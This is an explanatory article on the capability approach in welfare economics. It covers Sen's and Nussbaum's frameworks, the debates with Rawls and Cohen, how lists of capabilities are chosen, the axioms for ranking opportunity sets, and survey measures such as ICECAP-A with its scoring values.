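# Comparing deprivation across people with the capability approach

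## Why compare people by what they can do and be

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging and comparing how people's lives are going. Its users look at what people can do and be, such as whether they can feed themselves adequately, move about, get an education and take part in community life. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in 1979 with a lecture at Stanford University, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have developed it since. It is an alternative to two more familiar ways of comparing people, by their resources (usually their income) and by how satisfied they are.

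Comparing people by income, by satisfaction and by what they can do and be can give different answers about the same two people. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) described two poor people, A and B. A has a higher income and buys and eats more food, but also has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease, and ends up more undernourished and debilitated than B. If we also assume, beyond Sen's example, that the two are equally content because A long ago stopped expecting to feel well, then comparing incomes puts A ahead, comparing satisfaction puts them level, and comparing their strength for a day's work puts B ahead. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about who is better off, because they disagree about which facts a comparison should use.

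Something similar may have happened to British workers as a class in the early industrial period, a case Sen discussed. Between 1780 and 1820, the death rate apparently fell steadily while workers' material prosperity hardly rose. Between 1820 and 1840, prosperity seems to have grown a little while the death rate rose. Historians have long disputed the details, but if the pattern is right, anyone following incomes alone would have misjudged both periods.

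### Functionings, capabilities and conversion

A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. An opportunity that exists only on paper does not count. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. A citizen who can get to a polling station but chooses to stay at home has the capability without the functioning.

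A comparison also has to consider which opportunities a person can have at the same time. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both. Checking each opportunity separately would miss this predicament. The capability approach therefore uses the *capability set*, which contains all the combinations of functionings open to a person, of which she realises one.

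*Conversion factors* are the personal, social and environmental facts that determine how much functioning a person gets from a given resource. The standard example is a bicycle. How much mobility it provides depends on whether its owner has working legs and has learned to ride (personal), whether custom allows women to cycle (social), and whether there are decent roads (environmental).

Two people given identical rations can also differ a good deal in how well nourished they are. Sen listed the reasons: a higher metabolic rate or a larger frame, pregnancy or breastfeeding, a disease that hinders absorption, a colder climate, heavier labour, and social obligations that divert food to ceremonies and festivals. A record of what each person received would include none of these factors.

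Two people can be equally nourished and still have different opportunities. In Sen's example, two people are starving to the same degree, one because she is very poor and the other because his religion leads him to fast. Their nutritional functionings are the same, but he could eat and she could not, and most people would say this makes her situation worse. Sen concluded more generally that a person who would choose way of life A in any case can still lose something when B, C and D become unavailable. He accepted that the life someone actually leads deserves special weight, and suggested describing functionings in enough detail to reflect the choice, so that "fasting" and "starving" count as different things to be doing.

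### The contented disabled man

These distinctions show that capability differs from income and satisfaction, but they do not show that it matters more, or that it matters at all once the other two are known. Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) argues for both claims by testing three established views about what equality requires against the case of a disabled man.

Sen's example involves a fixed sum of income to be divided between two people. One has a disability and gets half as much utility from any income as the other, whom Sen called a "pleasure-wizard". Utility here means pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, taken as a descriptive fact about a person. Sen gave no formula, but to illustrate, suppose the disabled man's utility from an income *y* is √*y*, the other's is 2√*y*, and there are 100 units to share.

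A utilitarian wants the largest sum of utility. If the disabled man gets *a*, the sum is √*a* + 2√(100 − *a*), which is largest when one more unit of income would add the same utility for either man. That happens when 1/(2√*a*) = 1/√(100 − *a*), so *a* = 20. The disabled man, who was already worse off at every level of income, now also has a quarter of the other man's income. Sen did not claim that disabled people always gain less from extra income. Someone who can now afford a wheelchair may gain far more than anyone else would, and a utilitarian would then favour him. The objection requires only that a person could be badly off in total and also gain less utility than others from extra income.

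A natural fix is to equalise each person's total utility instead of maximising the sum. That requires √*a* = 2√(100 − *a*), which gives the disabled man 80. This seems like the right kind of answer, but the rule creates other problems. People who are miserable without champagne and caviar get the same kind of claim to extra income as he has. And if the rule for unequal cases is to help whoever has the least utility, the interests of one such person override those of a million others.

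Both views are forms of *welfarism*, the position that states of affairs should be judged only by people's utilities. The third view, which is not welfarist, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed comparing people by their *primary goods*, things that every rational person presumably wants: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. His difference principle permits inequalities in these goods only where they benefit those who have least. Because the principle takes no account of utility, it gives nothing extra for champagne tastes or for the disability. The man has the same rights and income as his neighbour, so he counts as equally well off, and each gets 50.

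So far, he still gets help under one of the three views. Sen then changed one fact by supposing that the man is cheerful, perhaps because he has a sunny disposition, low aspirations, or a faith that promises him a reward after death. His cheerfulness raises his total utility to the level of other people's but doesn't change how little he gains from an extra unit of income. In the worked example, this adds a constant of about 7.1 to his utility, so the two men have equal utility when each has 50.

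| Rule | Disabled man's share of 100 | His share if he is contented |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utility | 20 | 20 |
| Equal total utility | 80 | 50 |
| Difference principle | 50 | 50 |

None of the rules now gives him more than half, so no compromise between them will either, and he still cannot get about. Anyone who thinks he has a claim to help with that, such as a wheelchair or a ramp, must base the claim on something other than his utility and his stock of goods. Sen suggested basing it on what he is unable to do. Sen used the term "basic capabilities" for abilities such as moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community. He left the list open, though Nussbaum later drew one up, and he warned that combining several capabilities into one index would be a serious problem. In Sen's view, Rawls considered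 only the goods themselves and missed what they do for people. Welfarists did consider this, but measured it only by people's mental reactions.

The argument shows only that if the contented man has a claim, utility and primary goods cannot explain it. A determined welfarist can reply that the man has no claim, because he is as happy as anyone, the money would do more for somebody else, and nobody is entitled to tell him that his life is lacking.

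Sen took up that answer in 1985. Contentment is often a product of deprivation. People with no prospect of a thing learn not to want it, because wanting it would only hurt, so those whom society has treated worst may report modest desires that are largely fulfilled. A comparison based on satisfaction will then systematically understate their disadvantage. On paternalism, Sen distinguished what makes a person happy from what the person values. Someone can still value a thing they have learned to be happy without, so an observer who counts the disabled man's immobility as a loss may be agreeing with him. A welfarist can still hold that happiness is all that matters, whatever its causes, but must then accept that successful indoctrination can cancel a claim to help.

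### Replies from Rawls and Cohen

Sen quoted Rawls's view that hard cases, such as severe disability, can "distract our moral perception" by directing pity and anxiety towards people distant from us. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Ordinary people also differ in how well they can convert goods into capabilities, depending on their health, climate, working conditions and body size.

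Rawls later gave a better defence of primary goods. He had designed them to let citizens who disagree about the good life settle their claims on shared institutions. A standard for settling those claims has to be public, meaning that citizens can check from available information whether their institutions meet it. They can find out what rights and income each person has, but it is far harder to establish what each person could do with them. Rawls would leave illness and disability to legislators, who would address them once they know how common the various conditions are and what treatment costs.

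This is a serious reason for keeping capabilities out of a constitution's basic accounting. But it doesn't refute the claim that matters for comparing people, which is that two people with equal goods may be very unequally placed. Once the constitution is settled, legislators still need to know what people cannot do in order to decide how much to spend on which disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cautions against treating the two measures as straightforward rivals, since capability is a general measure of well-being and of the freedom to achieve it, while primary goods are one element in a larger theory of political justice. How much the demand for a public standard should worry users of the capability approach depends on how well capabilities can be observed in practice.

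Another option is to count more things as goods. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin included people's mental and physical powers among their resources, so a man who cannot walk lacks a resource however much money he has. Sen's 1979 argument by elimination did not cover this option, which accounts for the disabled man's disadvantage quite well. It works less well when the obstacle is a flight of stairs or a custom that keeps women from riding bicycles, because nothing is then missing from the person's own powers.

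The objection that did most to change the approach came from a sympathiser, the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), he accepted Sen's case against judging how people fare by their goods or their utility. He agreed that one has to look at a person's level of nutrition, rather than their food supply or enjoyment of eating, and that a man who has learned to smile in adversity keeps his claim to compensation. He rejected, however, the name Sen gave to this middle ground. Goods make people able to do things, but they also bring benefits that require no action from the person. When engineers drain a malarial marsh, the infant asleep nearby becomes safer, and it would be strained to call her gain a new ability.

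Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, a defence of Sen, reports a sharper version of the criticism from Cohen's later work, that Sen had adopted an "athletic" image of the person, as if life were valuable only so far as people actively choose most facets of it. Sen denied intending this. He can mostly answer the criticism in his own terms, because functionings include states as well as activities, and a person can be well nourished or free of malaria without having exercised any capability. But this answer implies that capabilities alone are not enough for a comparison, and that some achieved states count in their own right. Such states have to count in any case for infants, and for people with advanced dementia or serious brain damage, who cannot choose among options at all.

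Sen's negative conclusion therefore still holds after the exchange: utility and primary goods, even together, leave out something that matters in comparing people. Sen had noted at the end of his lecture that this conclusion would stand even if readers rejected capabilities as the remedy. The remedy also holds in a broader form that counts achieved functionings alongside capabilities. Happiness still matters too. Sen always treated it as one valuable thing among several, and Cohen's own proposal, equal access to what he called "advantage", included welfare along with other things.

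### Absolute in capability, relative in income

The distinction between resources and capabilities also clears up an old dispute about whether poverty is relative. In 1984 Rhodes Boyson, then Britain's Minister of Social Security, told Parliament that people on the poverty line in the United States earned more than fifty times the average income of someone in India. He took this to show that the idea of relative poverty was empty. On the other side, the sociologist Peter Townsend had argued that, for lack of a better criterion, the income regarded as sufficient should rise and fall with average incomes. Critics complained that this confuses poverty with inequality.

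Sen found an answer in Adam Smith, who observed that the clothing and shoes people need to appear in public without shame depend on their society's customs. People need different goods in different societies to achieve the same thing. Where most households have a car and a television, a person needs more goods to visit friends, entertain them and follow what others are talking about than in a village where nobody owns either.

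Let *c* be a fixed level of some capability and *y*(*c*, *S*) the lowest income at which a person in society *S* can reach it. For being well nourished, *y* may be much the same in rich and poor societies. For taking part in social life, *y* rises as other people in the society grow richer. A poverty standard that holds *c* constant is therefore absolute in capabilities but relative in income.

Sen distinguished this from two other reasons why richer countries draw higher poverty lines. First, the same goods sometimes cost more there at prevailing exchange rates. Second, as more people reach once-rare levels of capability, a society may raise the minimum it considers acceptable. This second change alters *c* itself, so poverty becomes relative in capabilities too. Two people can therefore agree that an income line should rise but disagree about whether the underlying standard has changed.

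On this account, Townsend's rule is at best an approximation, because deprivation involves two kinds of basic capability. Those like appearing in public without shame call for a line that rises in proportion to average income, while those like nutrition call for a fixed line. Even a well-chosen line is set for a typical member of the society, and the person with the parasite or the wheelchair needs more than that to reach the same *c*.

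## Choosing which capabilities count

Tying an income line to a fixed level of capability requires first choosing which capability. Any comparison of people by what they can do and be requires the same kind of choice, because the possibilities are endless and no survey can cover them all.

The choice of capabilities affects who appears worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that studies comparing outcomes for men and women nearly always find women worse off. If the comparison also covers people's relationships and their opportunity to care for others, the result is less clear-cut. Analysts can't avoid the choice by not drawing up a list, because the survey's questions then serve as one. Sen (2005) observed in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that permanently excluding a capability from the list gives it a weight of zero in every evaluation.

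### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum wants one list of capabilities for every country. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she starts from human dignity, asks what must be available to a person for their life to be worthy of it, and arrives at ten central capabilities.

| Capability | What a person should be able to do or be |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, including in reproduction, with enough food and decent shelter |
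| Bodily integrity | Travel freely, be safe from assault (including at home), and make their own sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create with the help of a proper education, express themselves and worship freely, and enjoy pleasure without needless pain |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting their emotional growth |
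| Practical reason | Work out their own idea of a good life and plan for it |
| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, and have the standing of an equal, free from discrimination |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property, and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum holds that a society must guarantee every citizen a minimum level of each of the ten capabilities on her list. A society that leaves people below any of these thresholds is not fully just, however rich it is. She does not say where the thresholds lie. She keeps the capabilities abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them, and she expects the results to differ between countries. A free-speech law that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive for the United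 States. She also leaves open what justice requires once everyone is above the thresholds.

Having plenty of one capability does not make up for a lack of another. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, holds that the central capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, so measuring them all on one numerical scale distorts them. She accepts that a government may have to set temporary priorities, but holds that it wrongs its citizens if it neglects one capability to promote the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a sporting icon who cannot read. His fame and income don't make up for his illiteracy, and on this view the right response is to address the illiteracy itself where possible.

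Nussbaum does not choose the capabilities on her list by how strongly people prefer them. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal for the freedom to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote. She still counts the vote as a basic entitlement and the freedom to ride without a helmet as a minor matter. In her view, losing the vote is a different kind of harm, which no citizen should have to bear.

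Stein objects on utilitarian grounds that Nussbaum's theory requires enormous spending to raise people towards a threshold even when they will benefit very little. He adds that she has no principle for choosing between two people below the threshold, even when helping one would do far more good than helping the other, and that she borrows from utilitarianism to fill the gap without saying so. A defender can accept the high spending as part of what an entitlement means. The lack of a principle is harder to defend, because many of the comparisons that matter in practice are between two people who are both deprived.

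### Sen's open list

Sen has drawn up lists of capabilities himself, but he objects for three reasons to "one pre-determined canonical list" that theorists choose without public discussion.

People compare capabilities for different purposes, which call for different lists. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen to help design an index of human development for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). They settled on a very short list of capabilities because they wanted a figure that anyone could calculate from available statistics and compare with gross domestic product. The same list would not help anyone decide which human rights to protect.

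Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks this ability has come to matter to all Indians since the internet spread. Even where conditions stay the same, people can come to understand them better. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that earlier writers had barely noticed, such as freedom from a fixed role in the family.

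Sen leaves the selection of capabilities to public reasoning. A claim that a capability matters has to survive open and informed discussion, which a vote or opinion survey alone does not provide. The discussion must include people from outside the society, who may notice its parochial prejudices. Where the government jails its critics, a lack of objections does not show that a claim has survived open discussion.

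Nussbaum's and Sen's positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has revised it over the years. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every list, and he calls hers extremely useful for specifying minimal rights. They still disagree about whether a philosopher may present a list as justified before the public has accepted it. Nussbaum argues that Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists could be right before most people agreed with them. She also argues that making women's claim to education depend on what their nation believes would give in to the kind of adapted preference that Sen has always distrusted. Her argument is convincing for a short list of severe deprivations. It is less convincing for an item such as living in relation to other species, because a society that left it out after a free discussion would not obviously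 be making a mistake.

### Procedures for drawing up a list

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Morten Byskov has identified at least 14 methods for choosing capabilities in the literature. Some derive capabilities from a basic value, while others rely on deliberation, surveys or convenience.

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns set rules for the process and left the content open. Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, proposed five criteria:

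1. The authors of a list should state every item explicitly, so that others can dispute it.
2. They should explain and defend the method that produced it.
3. They should pitch it at a level of abstraction that suits its use, whether philosophical, legal or political.
4. If they mean to apply it to data or policy, they should first draw up an ideal list and then a second one that allows for practical limits.
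5. The list should include every important element, and no element should reduce to another.

When she applied her procedure to gender inequality in Western societies, existing studies showed that women were worse off than men in some dimensions, better off in a few and about level in others. The fourth criterion is probably the most useful in practice. Studies often leave out a capability because nobody collected the data, and without the ideal list, readers could assume the researchers thought it didn't matter. But two teams could meet all five criteria and still produce different lists.

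The development economist Sabina Alkire gives the people whose lives are being assessed a larger role in choosing capabilities. In her method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, philosophers first identify the basic dimensions of a good life by asking repeatedly why people do what they do, until they reach reasons that have no further reason behind them. The seven dimensions are life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Members of a local group then discuss with a facilitator what they need and what they want to do about it, using the dimensions as prompts so that they don't overlook a whole area of life. When Alkire used a participatory approach to assess aid projects in Pakistan, she found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material gains, which a planner who looked only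 at earnings would have missed.

*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* is an ambitious attempt to let poor people define the dimensions. Researchers at Oxford University and ATD Fourth World, an international movement of people with direct experience of poverty, began the study in 2016 in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in poverty, academics and practitioners whose work deals with poverty all took part as researchers. According to ATD Fourth World's *Unveiling the Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, each of these groups first described poverty separately, so that the academics could not decide how the others described it. The groups in each country then agreed on a national set of dimensions. The International Science Council reports that representatives of the six national teams then met and merged their 71 dimensions into nine.

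ATD Fourth World arranges the nine under three headings:

- **Lack of resources:** lack of decent work; insufficient and insecure income; material and social deprivation.
- **Core experience:** disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance.
- **Relational dynamics:** institutional maltreatment; social maltreatment; unrecognised contributions.

The researchers also named five factors that modify how people experience all of these: identity, location, timing and duration, cultural beliefs, and the environment together with environmental policy.

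Policymakers already knew about the lack of resources but had rarely considered the other six dimensions, which came up in both Tanzania and France. The final meeting had the task of finding dimensions that all six countries shared, which makes this similarity weaker evidence. The nine dimensions are also not a list of capabilities. Income is a means to capabilities, and struggle and resistance is something people do about their poverty, so it would be odd to score someone as worse off for it. Maltreatment and disempowerment fit better, and they overlap with Nussbaum's affiliation and control over one's environment. Researchers can also turn them into survey questions. France's statistics office has since added questions on institutional maltreatment to a national survey, according to an article for MPPN, an international network on multidimensional poverty.

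### Is a fixed list paternalist?

Critics of a universal list worry that it lets a philosopher tell other people how to live. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure the capability and leave the functioning to the individual. The Amish believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. A woman who believes in the seclusion of women can endorse liberties for all women and use few of them herself. Nussbaum also makes the same charge against anyone who praises freedom as good in general, as she thinks Sen does, because this implies that a life of obedience within a strict religion is a lesser life. She argues that a short list of entitlements for political purposes does not imply this.

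This is a good answer on behalf of individuals, but it doesn't fully answer citizens who would collectively have chosen a different list. Nussbaum replies that she offers her list as a basis for persuasion, and that other countries may impose sanctions or use force only over grave crimes against humanity.

Robeyns thinks capability theorists need not worry so much about being called paternalistic. In *Capabilitarianism* (2016), she argues that adults make systematic mistakes that harm their own interests, which may justify modest paternalism. A welfare state with generous benefits may also require people to learn to read or to gain qualifications for work. She thinks a theory can sometimes promote functionings directly and still be a capability theory.

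Leaving the list open does not avoid value judgements either. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable, although no process of deliberation established that it is. This commitment is much less extensive than a list of ten entitlements, but Sen still makes it on everyone's behalf.

### Does an open list give any guidance?

The opposite complaint is that Sen's position is too vague to use. Nussbaum points out that freedoms conflict. A rich donor's freedom to fund campaigns reduces the worth of other people's votes, and a factory's freedom to pollute takes clean air from its neighbours. At a discussion in 2001, Sen told her that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it, just as men can misuse their strength to beat women. This did not satisfy Nussbaum, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom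 to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves.

Sen's better defence is that he speaks of the lives people have *reason to value*, which allows him to judge what their options contain. But the phrase is ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish three readings: what a person has concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection or public deliberation, and what is valuable whether or not she thinks so. If a woman has thought about seclusion and chosen it, the freedom to leave the house may not count for her on the first reading, but it can on the third.

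Vagueness also makes it easier for people to fit the list of capabilities to their own politics. In *Sen and the Measurement of Justice and Capabilities*, the sociologist Sylvia Walby (2012) examined the UNDP's indicators and a British framework for measuring equality, both of which claim Sen as their inspiration. She found that his theory did not constrain changes to their content, whether radical or neoliberal. Sen's name gave particular lists authority, although he denies that his approach can produce a list by itself.

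Sen regards the need for explicit choices as a strength of the approach. He rightly argues that using income to measure how well off people are also involves value judgements, but these are hidden in market prices, where nobody debates them. Robeyns's criteria would make a self-serving selection easier to spot, but would not stop a government department from making one. Nussbaum's fixed list offers only partial protection, because she leaves each society to set the thresholds. A government could endorse all ten capabilities and then define an adequate education as two years of primary school.

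### Trivial capabilities

When a tenth brand of washing powder reaches the shops, customers gain a capability, but nobody would call them deprived if the brand disappeared again. The obvious explanation is that the extra choice makes no difference to how well anyone's life goes, whereas schooling and medical care make a large difference. A welfarist can generalise that capabilities matter only when they promote wellbeing. If so, we should compare people's wellbeing, and a list of capabilities is at best a rough guide to it.

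The force of this depends on what wellbeing means. If it means happiness or the satisfaction of desires, the welfarist has to explain away the apparent deprivation of the cheerful man who cannot get about, and has to rank the motorcyclist's freedom to ride without a helmet above the indifferent citizen's freedom to vote. If it means a life that goes well in some broader sense, capability theorists mostly agree already, since they hold that being healthy and educated are parts of a good life as well as means to it. Even then, some options are valuable for reasons other than a person's own wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Sen's view with someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice in dangerous places. Her choice makes her worse off, but she still has reason to want the option.

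The washing powder example shows that capability cannot be measured by counting options, but Sen never proposed this. He counts eradicating malaria from a district as a gain in capability, even though the number of options there does not rise, since people lose the "option" of living in a malarial area. The washing powder example also shows that choosing which capabilities to list requires some standard beyond the idea of capability itself, such as dignity, public reasoning or wellbeing. A trivial choice can become important. If one brand turned out to damage people's skin, the ability to choose another would belong in a study of health.

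### Thresholds or degrees

Suppose that Asha can walk to the end of her street but no further, that Ben cannot leave his bed, and that both are below the threshold for mobility. If we record only whether each person is below the threshold, both have a claim on their society and neither ranks ahead of the other. If Asha's condition worsens until she too is confined to bed, the record stays the same.

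To put Ben behind Asha, we also need the size of the gap, *z* − *x*. Sen says that a judgement must consider how far each capability is realised. He rejects any fixed order of priority between capabilities because it would let the tiniest improvement in a higher-ranked one outweigh a large change in a lower-ranked one. Measuring the gaps requires finer data than a threshold test does, and comparing gaps in different capabilities also requires weights.

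An evaluator who adopts Nussbaum's list can record people's levels under its ten headings and keep her thresholds for deciding where injustice begins. Nussbaum also recommends the list for comparing people's quality of life. With an open list, the evaluator also has to state a purpose. If Ben can read and Asha cannot, a council allocating home care should put Ben first, and one allocating places in a reading class should put Asha first.

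## Measuring opportunities when only outcomes are observed

The comparison of Asha and Ben assumed that somebody knows what each of them can do. An interviewer can easily find out whether Asha left her street last week. But under the capability approach, her deprivation depends on what she could have done, and nobody can observe the trips that people decide not to make.

### From goods to a capability set

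Sen put the relation between goods and capabilities into symbols in a short book of 1985, *Commodities and Capabilities*. A person has a bundle of goods, *x*. People want goods for their characteristics, such as the calories in rice or the speed of a bicycle, so a function *c* turns the bundle into a list of characteristics, *c*(*x*), which is the same for everyone. A personal conversion function *f* then turns the characteristics into functionings:

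*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

The result, *b*, lists how well nourished the person is, how much she gets about, and so on. Conversion factors such as a disease or a lack of roads make *f* differ between people. Each person can also choose among several conversion functions, because she can use the same goods in different ways. If *F* contains all the conversion functions open to her, and *X* all the bundles she could obtain, her capability set is

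*Q* = {*f*(*c*(*x*)), for every *f* in *F* and every *x* in *X*}

In words, it contains every combination of functionings that she could reach by some use of some bundle within her means.

Suppose Mina and Joel each have 12 units of money a week for food and bus fares. A unit spent on fares gives either of them one unit of mobility, *m*. A unit spent on food gives Mina one unit of nourishment, *n*, but gives Joel only half a unit, because he has a parasite. Mina can reach any combination with *n* + *m* ≤ 12, and Joel any with 2*n* + *m* ≤ 12. Joel spends everything and reaches *n* = 4 and *m* = 4. Mina reaches the same point by spending 8, and gives the other 4 to her brother. A survey of nourishment and mobility would record no difference between them. But Mina could be twice as well nourished without travelling any less, while Joel cannot improve one functioning without giving up some of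 the other.

A survey of functionings gives only one point, *b*, but the theory requires the whole of *Q*. Asking about incomes helps establish *X*, but to establish *F* an interviewer would need to know about the parasite and everything else that affects what Joel gets from his goods.

A person's options sometimes depend on what somebody else decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two spouses with infants or relatives who need a lot of care. Either spouse could take a demanding job, but only if the other does not. A researcher who interviewed them separately would count this opportunity twice, although only one of them can take such a job. It therefore helps to know which spouse actually has one.

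### Ranking sets of options

Even with a complete list of everyone's options, we often couldn't tell who has more opportunity. Mina has every option Joel has, so her set is at least as good by any sensible rule, but in most pairs of people, each has some options the other lacks.

Economists have studied this problem in the abstract. In the framework that Ryan (2012) sets out, there is a finite list of possible options, and any non-empty selection from it is an opportunity set. *A* ≽ *B* means that set *A* gives at least as much freedom of opportunity as set *B*. The theorist lays down axioms that a ranking ought to satisfy and works out which rankings satisfy them all. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three:

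1. Any two sets with a single option give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice: {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
2. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank. If *z* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*z*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*z*}.

If the ranking is also transitive, these three harmless-looking axioms force it to rank sets by the number of options they contain. Since {*x*} ~ {*y*}, adding *z* to both sides gives {*x*, *z*} ~ {*y*, *z*}. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of equal size rank equally, and the second axiom puts larger sets above smaller ones.

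Suppose there are three jobs: nursing, cleaning sewers by day and cleaning sewers by night. The first axiom ranks {nursing} equal to {sewers by day}. The second ranks {sewers by day, sewers by night} above {sewers by day}, so the pair of sewer jobs also ranks above {nursing}. A woman who could only be a nurse would therefore gain freedom by moving to a town where she could only clean sewers but could choose her shift. The third axiom also implies, oddly, that adding sewers by night to both {nursing} and {sewers by day} leaves the two sets equal, although the first now offers a choice of occupation and the second only a choice of hours.

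Counting options fails here because the axioms use no information about what the options are. The first axiom is defensible if "freedom" means only the amount of choice, but it is plainly wrong as a judgement about how well placed someone is.

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, considered the person's preferences among the options as well as freedom of choice. A simple rule of this kind would rank one set above another if its best option is better and it has at least as many options. If the woman prefers nursing, this rule no longer ranks the sewer jobs above it but leaves the two sets unranked, because nursing is the better option but there are more sewer jobs. However, using preferences brings back the problem of the contented disabled man, because people who have learned not to want something will rank it low.

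Other theorists have looked at the range of options in a set, so that a second shift in the sewers adds less than a different occupation would, or have counted only options that a reasonable person might choose. Counting also fails when options come in continuous amounts, as Mina's and Joel's do, because both sets contain infinitely many points. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, developed separate axioms for such sets. But ranking who is better placed requires some judgement of how good or how different the options are. Computed measures of options in machine learning face the same difficulty.

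### What surveys can ask instead

Most researchers have used achieved functionings as proxies for capabilities. *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al‐Janabi, 2017) gives the example of treating survey answers about whether a person has been assaulted as evidence of their capability to avoid bodily harm. An achievement is usually good evidence of an opportunity, since anyone who reads a newspaper can read, but someone who never opens one may be unable to read or may prefer the radio. Achievements can also mislead when people give up one functioning to secure another. For example, a woman may truthfully report that nobody has attacked her because she stays indoors after dark for fear of attack.

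An interviewer can reduce the ambiguity by asking people why they don't do something. Surveys of material deprivation in the European Union distinguish households that lack an item because they cannot afford it from those that lack it for some other reason. A similar question would distinguish the man in Sen's example who chooses to fast from the woman who is starving. But a person who gave up hope of having something long ago may say she does not want it, and asking only whether people can afford something misses obstacles other than money, such as a flight of stairs or a husband's disapproval.

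Paul Anand and colleagues used questions about ability itself. According to *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013), they drew more than 50 capability indicators from a large British household survey, including whether people could eat certain foods or get access to family planning. Paula Lorgelly and colleagues later produced OCAP-18, an 18-item questionnaire for evaluating public health programmes. Specific questions are easier to answer than general ones, but each covers only one ability, so they would miss the single parent's predicament.

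Statisticians can also treat a capability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from its visible effects, using a latent-variable model. For children's education, a simple version is

*y*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*q* + *e*ⱼ and *q* = *γz* + *u*

where *q* is the child's unobserved capability, the *y*ⱼ are observed results such as enrolment, attendance and reading, and *z* is a circumstance such as the distance to school. The coefficients *λ*ⱼ and *γ* measure the strength of each link, and *e*ⱼ and *u* are errors. The model uses several imperfect indicators together and makes conversion factors explicit. However, anything that moves all the indicators at once can end up in *q*. If a community cares little for schooling, its children will do badly on all three indicators even if a good school is next door. The estimate is also a single number for each capability, so it does not show which combinations a child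 could have.

### ICECAP-A

Health economists in Britain developed ICECAP-A, a questionnaire on which adults report their own capabilities. They held 36 interviews with members of the public about what mattered in their lives, and 18 more to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The questionnaire has five attributes, each with four levels from no capability (1) to full capability (4). For autonomy, a person chooses between being completely independent, independent in many things, independent in a few things, and not independent at all. Five digits therefore describe a person's state, with 4⁵ = 1,024 states possible.

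*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) uses a method called *best–worst scaling* to turn a state into a score. In the study, 413 British adults each considered 16 imaginary lives, each made up of one level of every attribute, and picked the best and worst thing about each life. One life might combine complete independence with a little friendship and no enjoyment. A level scores higher the more often people pick it as best, and lower the more often they pick it as worst. People picked having no love, friendship or support as worst more often than any other level. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for some people answering less consistently than others, then rescaled the results so that 11111 scores 0 and 44444 scores 1.

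| Attribute | Being able to | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feel settled and secure | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | Have love, friendship and support | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | Be independent | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
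| Enjoyment | Have enjoyment and pleasure | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

A person's score is the sum of five values. Someone in state 21231 scores 0.1013 − 0.0239 + 0.0836 + 0.1588 − 0.0026 = 0.3172. If their state improves to 43342, they score 0.8175. Gains at the bottom raise the score more than gains at the top. Going from no attachment to a little adds 0.12, while going from quite a lot to a lot adds 0.04.

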